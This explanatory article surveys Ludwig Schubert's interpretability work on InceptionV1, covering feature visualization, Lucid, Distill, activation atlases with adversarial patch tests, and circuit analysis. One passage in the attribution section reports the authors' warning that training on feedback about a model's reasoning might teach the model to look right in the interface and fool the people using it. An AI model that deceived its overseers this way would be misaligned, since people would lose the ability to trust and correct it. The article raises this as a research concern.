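# Ludwig Schubert's work on feature visualization and neural network circuits

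## Ludwig Schubert's career and the background to his research

Ludwig Schubert is a machine learning researcher who worked at Google Brain and later at OpenAI. His field is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on numbers, often millions of them. A training process sets these numbers from examples, so engineers can build a network that works well without knowing how it works. Between 2017 and 2021, Schubert and his colleagues published several articles about image classifiers, the networks that name the object in a photograph. They made pictures of what individual parts of a classifier detect, and later used the network's numbers to trace how those parts build on one another.

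Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that neural networks were inscrutable black boxes. He counts Chris Olah, Schubert's most frequent co-author, among the first to try to understand them systematically. Amodei watched much of this work from inside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which he admits colors his account. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), Schubert and his six co-authors expected that people who could see how a network reaches its decisions would be better able to oversee it.

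### From Google Brain to OpenAI

ML Anthology, an index of machine learning publications, lists sixteen items under Schubert's name, published from 2017 to 2021. Fifteen appeared in the online journal Distill, and Olah co-authored all fifteen.

The earliest publication is *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, which came out in November 2017. Schubert was then at Google Brain, and he was still there when *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* followed in March 2018. The group's next large project, in 2019, was on activation atlases, which are map-like pictures of what a network can represent. Olah and Schubert presented it on OpenAI's website in *Introducing Activation Atlases* and thanked three "co-authors at Google", Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and Ian Johnson. This wording places Schubert at OpenAI, so he moved there between the 2018 and 2019 publications. At OpenAI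 he belonged to the Clarity team, the interpretability group around Olah. He was still affiliated with OpenAI in March 2020, when the team began its series on neural network circuits. The index has no entry for him after 2021.

The one item outside Distill is *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which Felipe Petroski Such and ten co-authors published at the IJCAI conference in 2019. Schubert is the eighth listed author. A model zoo is a shared collection of trained networks, and these learned to play Atari video games by trial and reward.

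### How InceptionV1 processes an image

Most of Schubert's published work concerns one network, InceptionV1. It won the 2014 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. The 2017 and 2018 articles use its other name, GoogLeNet.

The network consists of layers. The first receives the photograph as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Each later layer computes new numbers from the output of earlier layers. The last produces a score for every class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

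The unit of computation within a layer is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias, b), and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The "max(0, …)" step is called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), and its result is the neuron's activation, or how strongly it fires. Suppose three earlier neurons have activations of 2, 1 and 3, the weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.2, and the bias is zero. The sum is 1 − 1 + 0.6, so the neuron's activation is 0.6. If the second activation rises from 1 to 3, the sum drops to −1.4 and the neuron's activation is zero. An earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training sets the weights and biases, which contain everything the network has learned.

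An image classifier uses convolution, which slides the same small grid of weights over the whole image instead of learning separate weights for each position, so a detector for a floppy ear works wherever the ear appears. In a 5×5 convolution, 25 weights connect a detector in the earlier layer to one in the later layer, with one weight for each relative position. These weights form a small picture in which a person can see, for instance, positive weights along a curve. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) relied on this layout in *Zoom In*, the essay that opened the circuits series.

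*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes the output of such a layer as a cube of activations. Two of its axes are the horizontal and vertical position in the image, and the third runs through the different detectors. There are three natural ways to cut it:

- A single cell is a neuron, one detector at one position.
- A whole sheet is a channel, one detector at every position.
- A column is everything the layer detects at one position.

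A layer has hundreds of channels and can have tens of thousands of neurons. The circuits articles often use "neuron" to mean a whole channel. This rarely causes confusion because all the neurons in a channel share the same weights.

The column's activations are a list of numbers that can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space with one axis per channel. *Feature Visualization* calls the set of all possible combinations of activations "activation space". A direction in that space is a weighted mixture of channels. A single channel is a direction with a weight of 1 for that channel and 0 for the rest. To measure how strongly a direction d is present in a column a, one multiplies the matching entries and adds the results: d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ and so on.

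Researchers need directions because some neurons are hard to interpret on their own. Unit 55 of layer mixed4e, which the articles shorten to 4e:55, responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded from examples like this that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network. A little over two years later, *Zoom In* defined a feature as a direction but still treated single neurons as the usual case.

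The layer names follow the order of computation. The first three layers (conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2) are plain convolutional layers. The next nine (mixed3a and mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, and mixed5a and mixed5b) are compound layers, which each run several branches in parallel. In many of these branches, a 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels before a 3×3 or 5×5 convolution is applied. When the circuits articles show "the weights" between two neurons across such a branch, they show the product of the two convolutions' weights. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification leaves out the ReLU between the two convolutions.

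Deeper layers detect more complex features. According to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, the Clarity team's 2020 survey of early vision, most units in conv2d0 are color-contrast detectors or Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle. Neurons in mixed3a still receive input from only a small patch of the photograph and respond largely to textures. Mixed3b has curve detectors, and mixed4c has a car detector that responds to wheels at the bottom of its patch and car windows at the top.

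In 2018 the group wrote that it used InceptionV1 because the network's neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though it did not yet know why. The group's early methods may therefore perform less well on networks that are harder to interpret.

### OpenAI Microscope

In 2019, anyone who wanted to check a claim about a particular neuron had to run the network and generate the images themselves. In April 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, a public website of neuron images that made most of this work unnecessary. OpenAI named Schubert, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter as the site's main contributors.

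The site contains millions of images and covers the networks that OpenAI called the "model organisms" of interpretability, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that many biology laboratories share. Besides InceptionV1, they include AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and a version of ResNet, a later design. OpenAI's announcement gives the number of networks as eight in one place and nine in another. InfoQ (2020) reported eight, and VentureBeat, in *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models*, reported nine.

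A visitor starts from a diagram in which each node is a layer, and opens a layer to see its hundreds of units. For each network, InfoQ lists three kinds of material: feature visualizations, which are images optimized to make a unit fire strongly; dataset photographs that make the unit fire strongly; and plots of the unit's response to families of synthetic images.

Before Microscope, Schubert had built a similar resource for *Feature Visualization*, an online appendix in which readers can click through every InceptionV1 channel from mixed3a to mixed5b. *Feature Visualization* describes the appendix as covering the whole network, but the appendix leaves out the earliest layers. Microscope extended the idea to several networks and more kinds of evidence. Showing every unit is scientifically useful because researchers who print only a dozen neurons can pick the ones that suit their argument,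 and a reader with access to all of them can look up the neighbors. People still have to interpret the images to work out what a neuron detects.

### Distill

The articles could include interactive diagrams because Distill accepted web pages. Most journals publish PDFs, which cannot hold a diagram that the reader operates. In *Distill*, an announcement of the journal's launch on March 20, 2017, Michael Nielsen (2017) described the ideal article as one environment for explanation, code, data and interactive visualization. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, for example, a reader can hover over a channel to see where in the photograph it fired, and can open a notebook of runnable code to repeat the analysis. Distill (2018) reported that by August 2018 the journal had published twelve papers and had more than a million readers. Over 6,000 people had opened the notebooks, about 3% of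 those who viewed the articles that linked to them.

Distill's working methods came from software engineering. Authors wrote in HTML and kept each article in a repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code and tracking changes to it. Reviewers raised objections in the repository's issue tracker, and the journal made the whole exchange public when it published the article. A build system turned every draft into a password-protected web page that authors could share early.

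The journal also wrote its own web framework, which it describes as research code, to provide the layout and scholarly apparatus of Distill articles. It is uncertain how much of the framework Schubert built, because Distill credits it collectively to "The Distill Template Authors". The articles do credit him with the software that produced the group's images and diagrams.

Reviewers at Distill assessed whether an article advanced the research community's discussion, communicated well, and made claims that matched its results. Several people who wrote for the journal also ran it, including Olah, who was one of its editors. Distill barred editors from handling their own papers and brought in outsiders where necessary. Ian Goodfellow handled the review of *Feature Visualization*, which went to three anonymous reviewers, and Justin Gilmer was acting editor for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.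 The circuits series was an experimental format for short invited articles and critical commentary. Distill could publish invited content without peer review, so an article's appearance in the journal does not by itself show that outside reviewers had examined it.

On July 2, 2021, Distill's editors stopped taking submissions, at first for a year and then indefinitely. They gave burnout among the journal's volunteers as one reason (Distill, 2021). Editors had spent 50 hours or more improving some early submissions, on top of their regular jobs, and then had to accept or reject work by the people they had coached. They had also lost faith in the journal's premise. They now thought that institutions open to unusual formats would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and that other institutions remained unconvinced. They acknowledged complaints that Distill published too many articles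 by its own editors. They defended those articles as valuable but conceded that the arrangement could look dubious from outside.

### What the contribution statements show

Schubert's publications have up to eleven authors, so the author lists show little about who did what. Many Distill articles end with an "Author Contributions" section that lists who did the writing, the research and the software. These sections are the best evidence of what Schubert himself contributed, and they are fairly specific.

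For *Feature Visualization*, Schubert made the diagrams on adding neurons together, dataset examples and blending one neuron into another, refined the other diagrams, and built the appendix. All three authors worked on Lucid, the open-source library used to make the images, but the paragraph on research contributions names only Olah and Mordvintsev. The contribution statement in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* similarly does not list Schubert under concepts or writing. It lists him as one of three main authors of Lucid and credits him with spreading the work of generating the diagrams over many computers.

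In *Zoom In*, Schubert again shares the credit for research tools, this time with Petrov, Carter and Nick Cammarata, but he now also has a research credit of his own, for a detailed analysis of high-low frequency detectors. These neurons fire where fine texture on one side meets a smooth or blurred area on the other.

The authors wrote the statements about themselves, and words such as "primarily" and "significantly" are imprecise. The statements are also a poor guide to each author's opinions. Olah wrote most of the text of *Zoom In*, drawing on the research and thinking of the whole Clarity team, and Cammarata helped to frame it. Schubert put his name to its claims about neural networks, as the other authors did, but the claims did not necessarily originate with him. His role in the work on high-low frequency detectors is clearer, because he is listed first on the full article about them,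 published in 2021. It is the only one of his sixteen publications that lists him first.

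## Making images of what a neural network detects, 2017–2019

In feature visualization, a computer adjusts an image until a chosen part of a neural network fires strongly. The process resembles training, except that the network's weights stay fixed. During training, the computer calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's errors, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced feature visualization in 2009. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compared the many ways of making it work and added some of their own.

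### Optimizing an image

The basic procedure is short:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and record the activation of the chosen channel.
3. Calculate how a small change in each pixel would raise that activation. These rates of change form the gradient.
4. Change the image slightly in the direction of the gradient, and return to step 2.

The procedure raises a number called its objective. For most images in the article, the objective is a channel's activation across the whole picture, which fills the picture with copies of the pattern the channel detects. The procedure can also optimize for one neuron at one position, or for a class such as "Labrador retriever". For classes, the group got better images by raising the score that goes into the softmax than by raising the probability that comes out. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise a probability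 is often to lower the scores of the other classes, which does little to make the image look like a Labrador.

On its own, this procedure works badly. The image fills with noise and fine, high-frequency patterns that look meaningless to a person but make the channel fire strongly. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a classifier. The authors did not fully understand the cause, but they traced part of it to layers that shrink the image by skipping positions or pooling neighboring activations. Calculating the gradient back through such a layer gives some pixels larger values than their neighbors, in a checkerboard pattern.

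Earlier researchers had tried several remedies. Some blurred the image at every step, which removes noise but also tends to weaken real edges. Others restricted the search to pictures from a generative model, a second network that has learned to produce realistic images. This gives the most photorealistic results, but it can be hard to tell which details come from the classifier and which from the generative model. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relied on two other techniques for their own images.

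The first is transformation robustness. Before each step, the program shifts, rescales and rotates the image by small random amounts. A noise pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect after a small shift, but a picture of an eye does not. In the tutorial for *Lucid*, the group's software library, the activation objective for one channel in mixed4a reached 2,420 after 512 steps without transformations, 1,853 with tiny shifts and 1,196 with a full set of transformations. The noisy image therefore scores higher on the objective, but researchers reject it because they want to know what the channel responds to in ordinary pictures.

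The second technique, preconditioning, changes the numbers that describe the image. Neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colors, so adjusting every pixel separately is an inefficient way to build a picture. The group instead described the image in the Fourier basis, as a sum of waves that range from broad gradations to fine ripples. They scaled the waves so that all frequencies had equal energy, which slows the growth of fine ripples. They also measured how red, green and blue vary together in the training photographs, and used a standard matrix method, the Cholesky decomposition, to convert them into three uncorrelated color values. In outline:

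image = C · F⁻¹(s · z)

Here z is the list of numbers the program adjusts, s is the scale for each frequency, F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels, and C turns the uncorrelated values back into red, green and blue.

Preconditioning changes the path that the optimization takes, but not which image is best. In the tutorial, the objective for another mixed4a channel reached 809 with plain pixels and 1,191 with Fourier waves and decorrelated colors, again after 512 steps. The authors could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images. Ordinary optimization kept improving slowly over very long runs, which suggests a difference in speed. But preconditioning reduced the high-frequency patterns even when they switched off every other remedy, which suggests that it also affects which images the search finds. They considered the section on preconditioning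 probably their biggest technical contribution, and credited it to Mordvintsev and Olah.

The full recipe ran for 2,560 steps with Adam, a common optimization algorithm, at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step, the program:

- padded the image by 16 pixels;
- shifted it by up to 16 pixels;
- scaled it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05;
- rotated it by up to 5 degrees;
- shifted it again by up to 8 pixels;
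- cropped off the padding.

### Dataset examples and diversity

An easier way to investigate a channel is to run the network on many photographs and look at those that activate the channel most. These dataset examples are real pictures, so they contain no strange artifacts. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert objected that they don't separate what causes a channel to activate from what only correlates with it. If the top photographs for a channel all show boats on water, the channel might respond to the boats, the water or both, and a researcher can't tell which from the photographs. An optimization that starts from noise should add water only if water raises the activation.

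This argument is strongest for things that appear in the optimized image. The channel may also respond to things missing from it, because optimization usually produces one extreme example and a channel can respond to several things. Dataset examples show more variety and include pictures that activate the channel only moderately, so the group used both kinds of image. Other researchers later tested how well such images help people predict a network's behavior.

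To get variety from optimization, the group made several images at once and rewarded them for being different. Their diversity term, which Mordvintsev introduced and Olah refined, borrows from style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the style of another. For each image, the program first calculates a Gram matrix G, which records how strongly each pair of channels i and j in a layer fires at the same positions:

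G(i, j) = Σ over positions (x, y) of activation(x, y, i) × activation(x, y, j)

Because the sum runs over all positions, G describes the textures in an image without recording where they are. The program then treats each matrix as a long vector and compares every pair of images, a and b, by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction:

C = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} (Gₐ · G_b) / (‖Gₐ‖ ‖G_b‖)

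The minus sign makes C larger when the images differ. The program maximizes C together with the channel's activation, so each image has to excite the channel in a different way.

Unit 143 of mixed4a shows why diverse images help. The ordinary optimized image contains eyes and downward curves, which might suggest that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the diverse images have no eyes, and one has upward curves. The authors revised their guess, proposing that the unit detects fur texture, and checked this against dataset examples, which broadly agreed. One showed a spoon with a color and texture similar to dog fur.

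Pushing the images to differ from one another can add unrelated details, such as eyes, or separate the images in unnatural ways. For a unit in mixed5a that responds to balls, a person might want one clear picture of a soccer ball and another of a tennis ball, but the method does not separate them so neatly.

The diverse images for unit 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars, also included foxes. Foxes and cars share no obvious concept, whereas fur texture, though broader than dog heads, is a single concept.

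If neurons are the wrong units for understanding a network, as 4e:55 suggests, directions in activation space might be better ones. *Feature Visualization* tested random directions and found that many seemed interpretable, though less often than single neurons. It also showed that adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a black-and-white mosaic. Readers can try other pairs in one of Schubert's interactive visualizations, which Google's announcement of the paper singled out for praise. The problem remained unsolved because, according to the paper, its authors had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions, or whether especially meaningful ones exist.

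### Lucid

Google released Lucid in March 2018 together with *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. It builds on DeepDream, Google's 2015 program for making psychedelic pictures with neural networks. A user can produce a feature visualization with one line of code that names a network and a channel. Behind that line are four parts:

- The image parameterization sets how numbers describe the image, for example as pixels or Fourier waves.
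- The transformations are the random shifts, scalings and rotations.
- The objective is the quantity to maximize. Users can add objectives together to make one image that excites two channels.
- The rendering loop, a function named render_vis, combines the other parts and runs the optimization.

A researcher can replace one part and leave the rest alone, which makes it easy to try a new objective or measure the effect of a single remedy.

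Lucid is no longer under active development. It needs version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, and the README file of *Lucid* describes it as research code that volunteers maintain, with no guarantee that it will work. A maintainer published the "first release in a while" in March 2021, according to the release notes on SourceForge (2021). A contributor proposed an upgrade to TensorFlow 2 in January 2023, but the proposal was still open when TensorFlow, which owns the repository, archived it on April 10, 2024. The code can still be read and copied. People who use PyTorch, another framework, can use Lucent, an adaptation of Lucid that Lim Swee Kiat started. Its documentation names Olah, Schubert and "many others" as the developers of the original.

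Lucid could also optimize things other than ordinary images. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) showed that the same method works for any description of an image that the computer can calculate gradients through, such as a semi-transparent image. An ordinary visualization of a single neuron does not show which parts of the picture matter most, so the group gave every pixel an opacity and placed the image over a new random background at each step. They also multiplied the objective by one minus the average opacity, which rewards transparency. Regions that matter little to the neuron should then become transparent, while the important ones stay visible. Mordvintsev developed this technique. Schubert and Nicola Pezzotti refined the final versions of the article's methods and designed its interactive diagrams, and Schubert did most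 of the work on the notebooks that let readers run the code.

### Semantic dictionaries and attribution

A picture of what a channel detects, such as a floppy ear, doesn't show whether the channel fired on a particular photograph or whether that affected the result. Schubert and his co-authors addressed both questions in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, using InceptionV1's recognition of a Labrador retriever as their main example. Schubert worked on the software.

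For the first question, they introduced the semantic dictionary. The program takes one position in the photograph, sorts the channels by how strongly they fire there, and shows each activation next to the channel's feature visualization. The reader sees a picture of a floppy ear, for example, rather than only a channel number and an activation. The authors preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. "Floppy ear" would describe several InceptionV1 detectors that seem to differ in the length, droop and surroundings of the ears.

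For the second question, they used attribution. Their method estimates a neuron's effect on a later result by multiplying two numbers:

attribution = activation × (rate at which the result rises with that activation)

If a floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 3, and each additional unit of activation would raise the Labrador score by 0.2, its attribution to "Labrador retriever" is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Attribution also works between neurons in different hidden layers, so a reader can start from the Labrador score, find that a floppy-ear channel supported it, and then look for the earlier channels that supported that channel.

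This differs from the more common saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the classification. A pixel means little by itself, and a highlighted ear does not show what the network detected there. Adding up attribution in a hidden layer also loses information, either about which detector mattered (if summed by position) or about where it fired (if summed by channel). To keep both kinds of information without showing tens of thousands of neurons, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to summarize each photograph's activations as a small set of groups.

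The formula treats the network as a simple weighted sum around the current image. This is nearly true between neighboring layers, where the authors considered attribution well founded, but it can fail across many layers. If a score rises only when two detectors fire together, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. The authors acknowledged recent evidence that many attribution methods are unreliable. From their experience with the method, they believed that attribution from high-level features to the output avoided the worst problems, but they reported no systematic test of this.

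More ambitiously, the authors also hoped that people could use interfaces like theirs to give feedback on how a model reaches its decisions, so that training would reward good reasons as well as good answers. People can train a model by rating its outputs, but some faults are hard to see there. A model may discriminate in subtle ways, or rely on reasoning that causes no harm in training but would cause harm later. Training on feedback about a model's reasoning is technically possible because a computer can calculate gradients through nearly all of the methods the interfaces use. The authors warned, however, that this would reward the model for looking right in the interface, and that the model might learn to fool the people who use it. The article does not try this kind of training.

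### Activation atlases

Semantic dictionaries describe one photograph at a time. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues wanted an overview of everything a layer commonly represents. Studying single neurons would not provide this, because networks rarely use them in isolation. The authors compared neurons to letters of the alphabet, which reveal much less about English than words do.

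They built an atlas of a layer as follows:

1. They ran InceptionV1 on one million random training photographs and recorded the layer's activations at one random position in each. This gave a million vectors, each with hundreds of numbers.
2. An algorithm called UMAP placed the vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
3. They divided the map into a grid and averaged the vectors in each cell.
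4. They made a feature visualization of each average and labeled it with the class that it most supported.

The last step needed a different objective. To visualize a direction v, researchers usually maximize its dot product with the activations h. The dot product can grow because h points more closely along v or simply because h gets longer. The group multiplied it by a power of the cosine similarity between h and v, which gives more weight to the angle:

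objective = (h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

The resulting map of mixed4c has regions of animal heads, fur, legs, ground, water, people, text and fruit. Comparing layers shows how ideas combine. Sand and water appear separately in mixed4c, where both support the class "sandbar", while mixed5b has images that combine the two.

Atlases of two similar classes revealed some of the network's mistakes. When the group compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one image on the shark side looked like a baseball. They concluded that the network used the same detector for a baseball's red stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. To test this, they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the network's classification to "great white shark", and a large one changed it to "baseball".

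The group tested ten such patches on 1,000 ImageNet photographs from each relevant class. The contribution statement credits Schubert with this numerical analysis, as well as with technical help throughout the project. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images, and in about 1 in 2 when the group chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size. The group also compared each patch with one of random noise, since a patch might work simply by covering part of the original object.

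In their OpenAI announcement, Olah and Schubert reported that a patch of noodles in the corner of a photograph of a frying pan fooled the network 45% of the time, while some other patches succeeded up to 93% of the time. They found the noodles especially interesting because the network had apparently learned that noodles often accompany woks. Noodles do not make a pan a wok, and they saw a similarity between this mistake and errors that lead to unfair or biased decisions.

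The patch test is stronger evidence than the pictures alone, because people used the atlas to make predictions that could have failed. But the group tested only one network, using photographs from its training set. They acknowledged that many class comparisons reveal no useful patch, that another method would probably find such patches more systematically, and that patches made by optimization are far more effective. The results show that an atlas can help a person discover a real weakness, but not how often it will.

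Carter and colleagues also listed limits of the atlas itself. It shows only what occurs in the sampled photographs, and averaging can hide important features if the grid cells are the wrong size. The layout depends on the settings of the mapping algorithm, and a smooth path across the map may not be smooth in the original space. Similar features land in unrelated places on different maps, which makes it hard to compare two layers or two versions of a network. The flat map also does not show how neurons combine to produce each vector.

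Olah and Schubert nevertheless wrote in their announcement that atlases had worked better than expected and gave them "increased optimism" that people could come to understand vision models in a strong sense. Only the two of them signed it, so it reflects Schubert's own views more closely than the longer articles do.

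## Reading algorithms from a network's weights, 2020–2021

Feature visualization shows what a neuron detects but not how the network detects it. To find out, the Clarity team began tracing the weights of InceptionV1 and published the results in Distill as a series of articles called Circuits. Counting each channel as one neuron, the network has about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to study one by one. Olah (2020) estimated in a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that the team understood about 3,000 of them quite well. Distill asked readers to treat the series as early-stage exploratory research.

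### Three speculative claims

*Zoom In*, the opening essay, makes three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. This is the universality hypothesis.

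Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative and modeled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong version of an idea was useful to state even if part of it might turn out to be false.

Schubert and his co-authors based the first claim on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. Other researchers doubted it, some because they thought image classifiers rely mainly on texture, and others because they thought people had misunderstood neurons that seemed meaningful. The evidence for universality was weaker. The authors called it anecdotal because they had seen only a few simple features, such as curve detectors, in several networks. If universality proved false, research on circuits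 could continue, but researchers could not compile a "periodic table of visual features" that held for many networks and would have to concentrate on a few important ones.

The essay also addressed how to judge such work, because interpretability researchers had no agreed standard. Some wanted a benchmark to score methods, and others wanted studies of how well the methods help users. Olah and colleagues pointed out that both measure whether a method is useful rather than whether its findings are true. They proposed studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, by making claims that an experiment could disprove. This is hard for a whole network but feasible for a small circuit, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

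One of the team's examples is a circuit in InceptionV1 with separate pathways for dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right. The pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to a head facing either way. Olah reported that when the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This result supports the team's account of the circuit, but it covers only a tiny part of what the network does. The team hoped that researchers could eventually break down statements about a whole model into statements about circuits, but they had not shown that this was possible.

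### Superposition

Polysemantic neurons, such as the cat-and-car neuron 4e:55, make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the connection represents 25 possible relationships that researchers can't separate.

A circuit in InceptionV1 suggests how a neuron can come to detect unrelated things. The layer mixed4c has a dedicated car neuron. The next layer could have had one too, but its weights spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition.

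They believed that superposition lets a network use fewer neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to terriers, another responds to spaniels, and both respond to cars. A later neuron can treat activity in both as a sign of a car, so two neurons carry three features. This fails if a terrier and a spaniel appear together, because their combined activity looks like a car. It works well for things that rarely occur together, as they argued about cars and dogs. Geometry also helps, because a space with n dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles to one another, but only n that are exactly at right angles.

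The car circuit is good evidence against one alternative explanation, that the network never managed to separate cars from dogs, because the network had a clean car detector and then mixed the feature into other neurons. The essay did not test whether the network mixed the feature because doing so saves neurons.

### High-low frequency detectors

Olah was the first to notice the high-low frequency detectors. The frequency of a pattern is how rapidly it changes across an image, so fine texture has a high frequency and a blurred background has a low one. Schubert, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, described fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond where high and low frequencies meet. Nobody on the team had expected to find these neurons, so they used them to check that their methods could also explain features people would not have guessed. Curve detectors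 are less surprising, since biologists had already found them in animals.

They first tested what the neurons detect, in three ways:

- They optimized images to activate the neurons. Every image had a fine pattern on one side and a smooth area on the other, even when the program rewarded the images for being different.
- They looked at the training photographs that activated a neuron most. Many showed a sharp, textured object against a blurred background, such as a microphone's lattice or a hummingbird's head feathers. Others showed a change of texture within an object, such as the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, so the neurons are not simply boundary detectors.
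- They plotted tuning curves, which show how a neuron's activation changes as one property of an image changes. Neuroscientists use the same method on animals. The program drew artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, then varied the angle of the dividing line and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each neuron preferred a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle.

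The tuning curves measure the response to frequency contrast precisely, but all the test images were variations on one pattern, so they can't reveal a response to something unrelated. The photographs and the diverse optimized images are better evidence on that point.

#### Two groups of earlier neurons

The team then looked at the weights. The network could have built detectors for different angles in at least two ways. It could have combined earlier neurons that already preferred an angle, or arranged neurons without such a preference differently for each detector.

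For neuron 110 of mixed3a, most of the strong weights from the previous layer, conv2d2, came from two groups of neurons. One group excited neuron 110 on the left and inhibited it on the right, and the other did the opposite. The same two groups appeared for every high-low frequency detector. One group responds to fine textures in general and the other to smooth ones, which supports the second explanation.

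To check that the groups were real, Schubert used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), this time to summarize weights instead of activations. The weights run from each earlier channel c, at each relative position (x, y), to each detector d. With two groups, the approximation is:

W(x, y, c, d) ≈ H(c) · S_H(x, y, d) + L(c) · S_L(x, y, d)

H and L list each earlier channel's share in the high-frequency and low-frequency groups. S_H and S_L are small maps of where each group excites or inhibits a detector. The method is "one-sided" because the maps can have negative values but the shares can't, which makes each group a simple sum of channels.

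The researchers then tested the groups themselves on artificial images, each with a single frequency. The high-frequency group responded to fine patterns and the low-frequency group to coarse ones, and the pattern's angle made little difference to either. The maps of the two groups' effects on a detector are almost opposite in sign, so where one group excites the detector, the other generally inhibits it.

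A toy example with invented numbers shows why this arrangement works. Suppose a detector responds to fine texture on the left and a smooth area on the right. Each group's activation is 1 on a side where its pattern is present and 0 where it is absent. The weights are +1 and −1, and the weighted sum passes through the ReLU.

| | Fine, left | Fine, right | Smooth, left | Smooth, right | Sum | Activation |
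|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | | |
| Matching image | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversed image | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Uniform fine texture | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A uniformly smooth image also gives zero. If the same weights sit above and below the center instead of left and right, the neuron detects a change from top to bottom. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used the high-low circuit as an example of this kind of symmetry, in which the weight pattern rotates from one detector to the next.

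The two groups may look especially tidy because of InceptionV1's design, in which the 1×1 convolution between conv2d2 and mixed3a already does something similar to NMF. The authors acknowledged this, and they found similar groups in networks without that structure. They also found an earlier neuron, conv2d2 181, that responds to contrasts between textures. It could have given the detectors their angle directly, but its weights are consistent with it being an ordinary member of the high-frequency group.

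#### How later neurons use the detectors

The network seems to use the detectors mainly to find the boundaries of objects. The authors ranked the neurons of the next layer, mixed3b, by the overall size of their weights from the high-low frequency detectors. Eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries. Others respond to bumps, lines, curves or textures.

Neuron 345 of mixed3b detects vertical boundaries. It combines frequency changes with edges, color contrasts and the ends of lines, and it responds about equally whichever side has the fine texture. Some neurons receive negative weights from high-low frequency detectors in places where an object should continue without a break. The authors inferred these roles from the weights. They did not remove the detectors and measure whether boundary detection got worse, which would have been a more direct test.

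Boundary detectors also show how reading weights can mislead. The team often multiplied the weights of successive layers to estimate a neuron's effect on another neuron two layers later. Suppose a boundary neuron adds the output of the toy detector to that of its mirror image, so that it fires at both kinds of transition. Fine texture on the left has a weight of +1 through one detector and −1 through the other. These cancel in the calculation, so the texture appears to have no effect. But the calculation leaves out the ReLU, which stops the two detectors from canceling each other. Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used neuron 345 to warn about this error in *Visualizing Weights*.

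#### The same detectors in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in three other networks. These detectors appeared about 29% of the way through the layers in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50, and about 33% of the way through in InceptionV4, as in InceptionV1. A version of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, also had some possible detectors.

NMF on AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 again gave one high-frequency and one low-frequency group, with nearly opposite maps. This is better evidence for universality than *Zoom In* offered, because both the neurons and the weights that produce them look alike across the networks. But the evidence still covers one simple feature in a few convolutional networks, and the comparison relies largely on pictures rather than a measure of similarity. Other researchers later looked for such detectors in animal brains.

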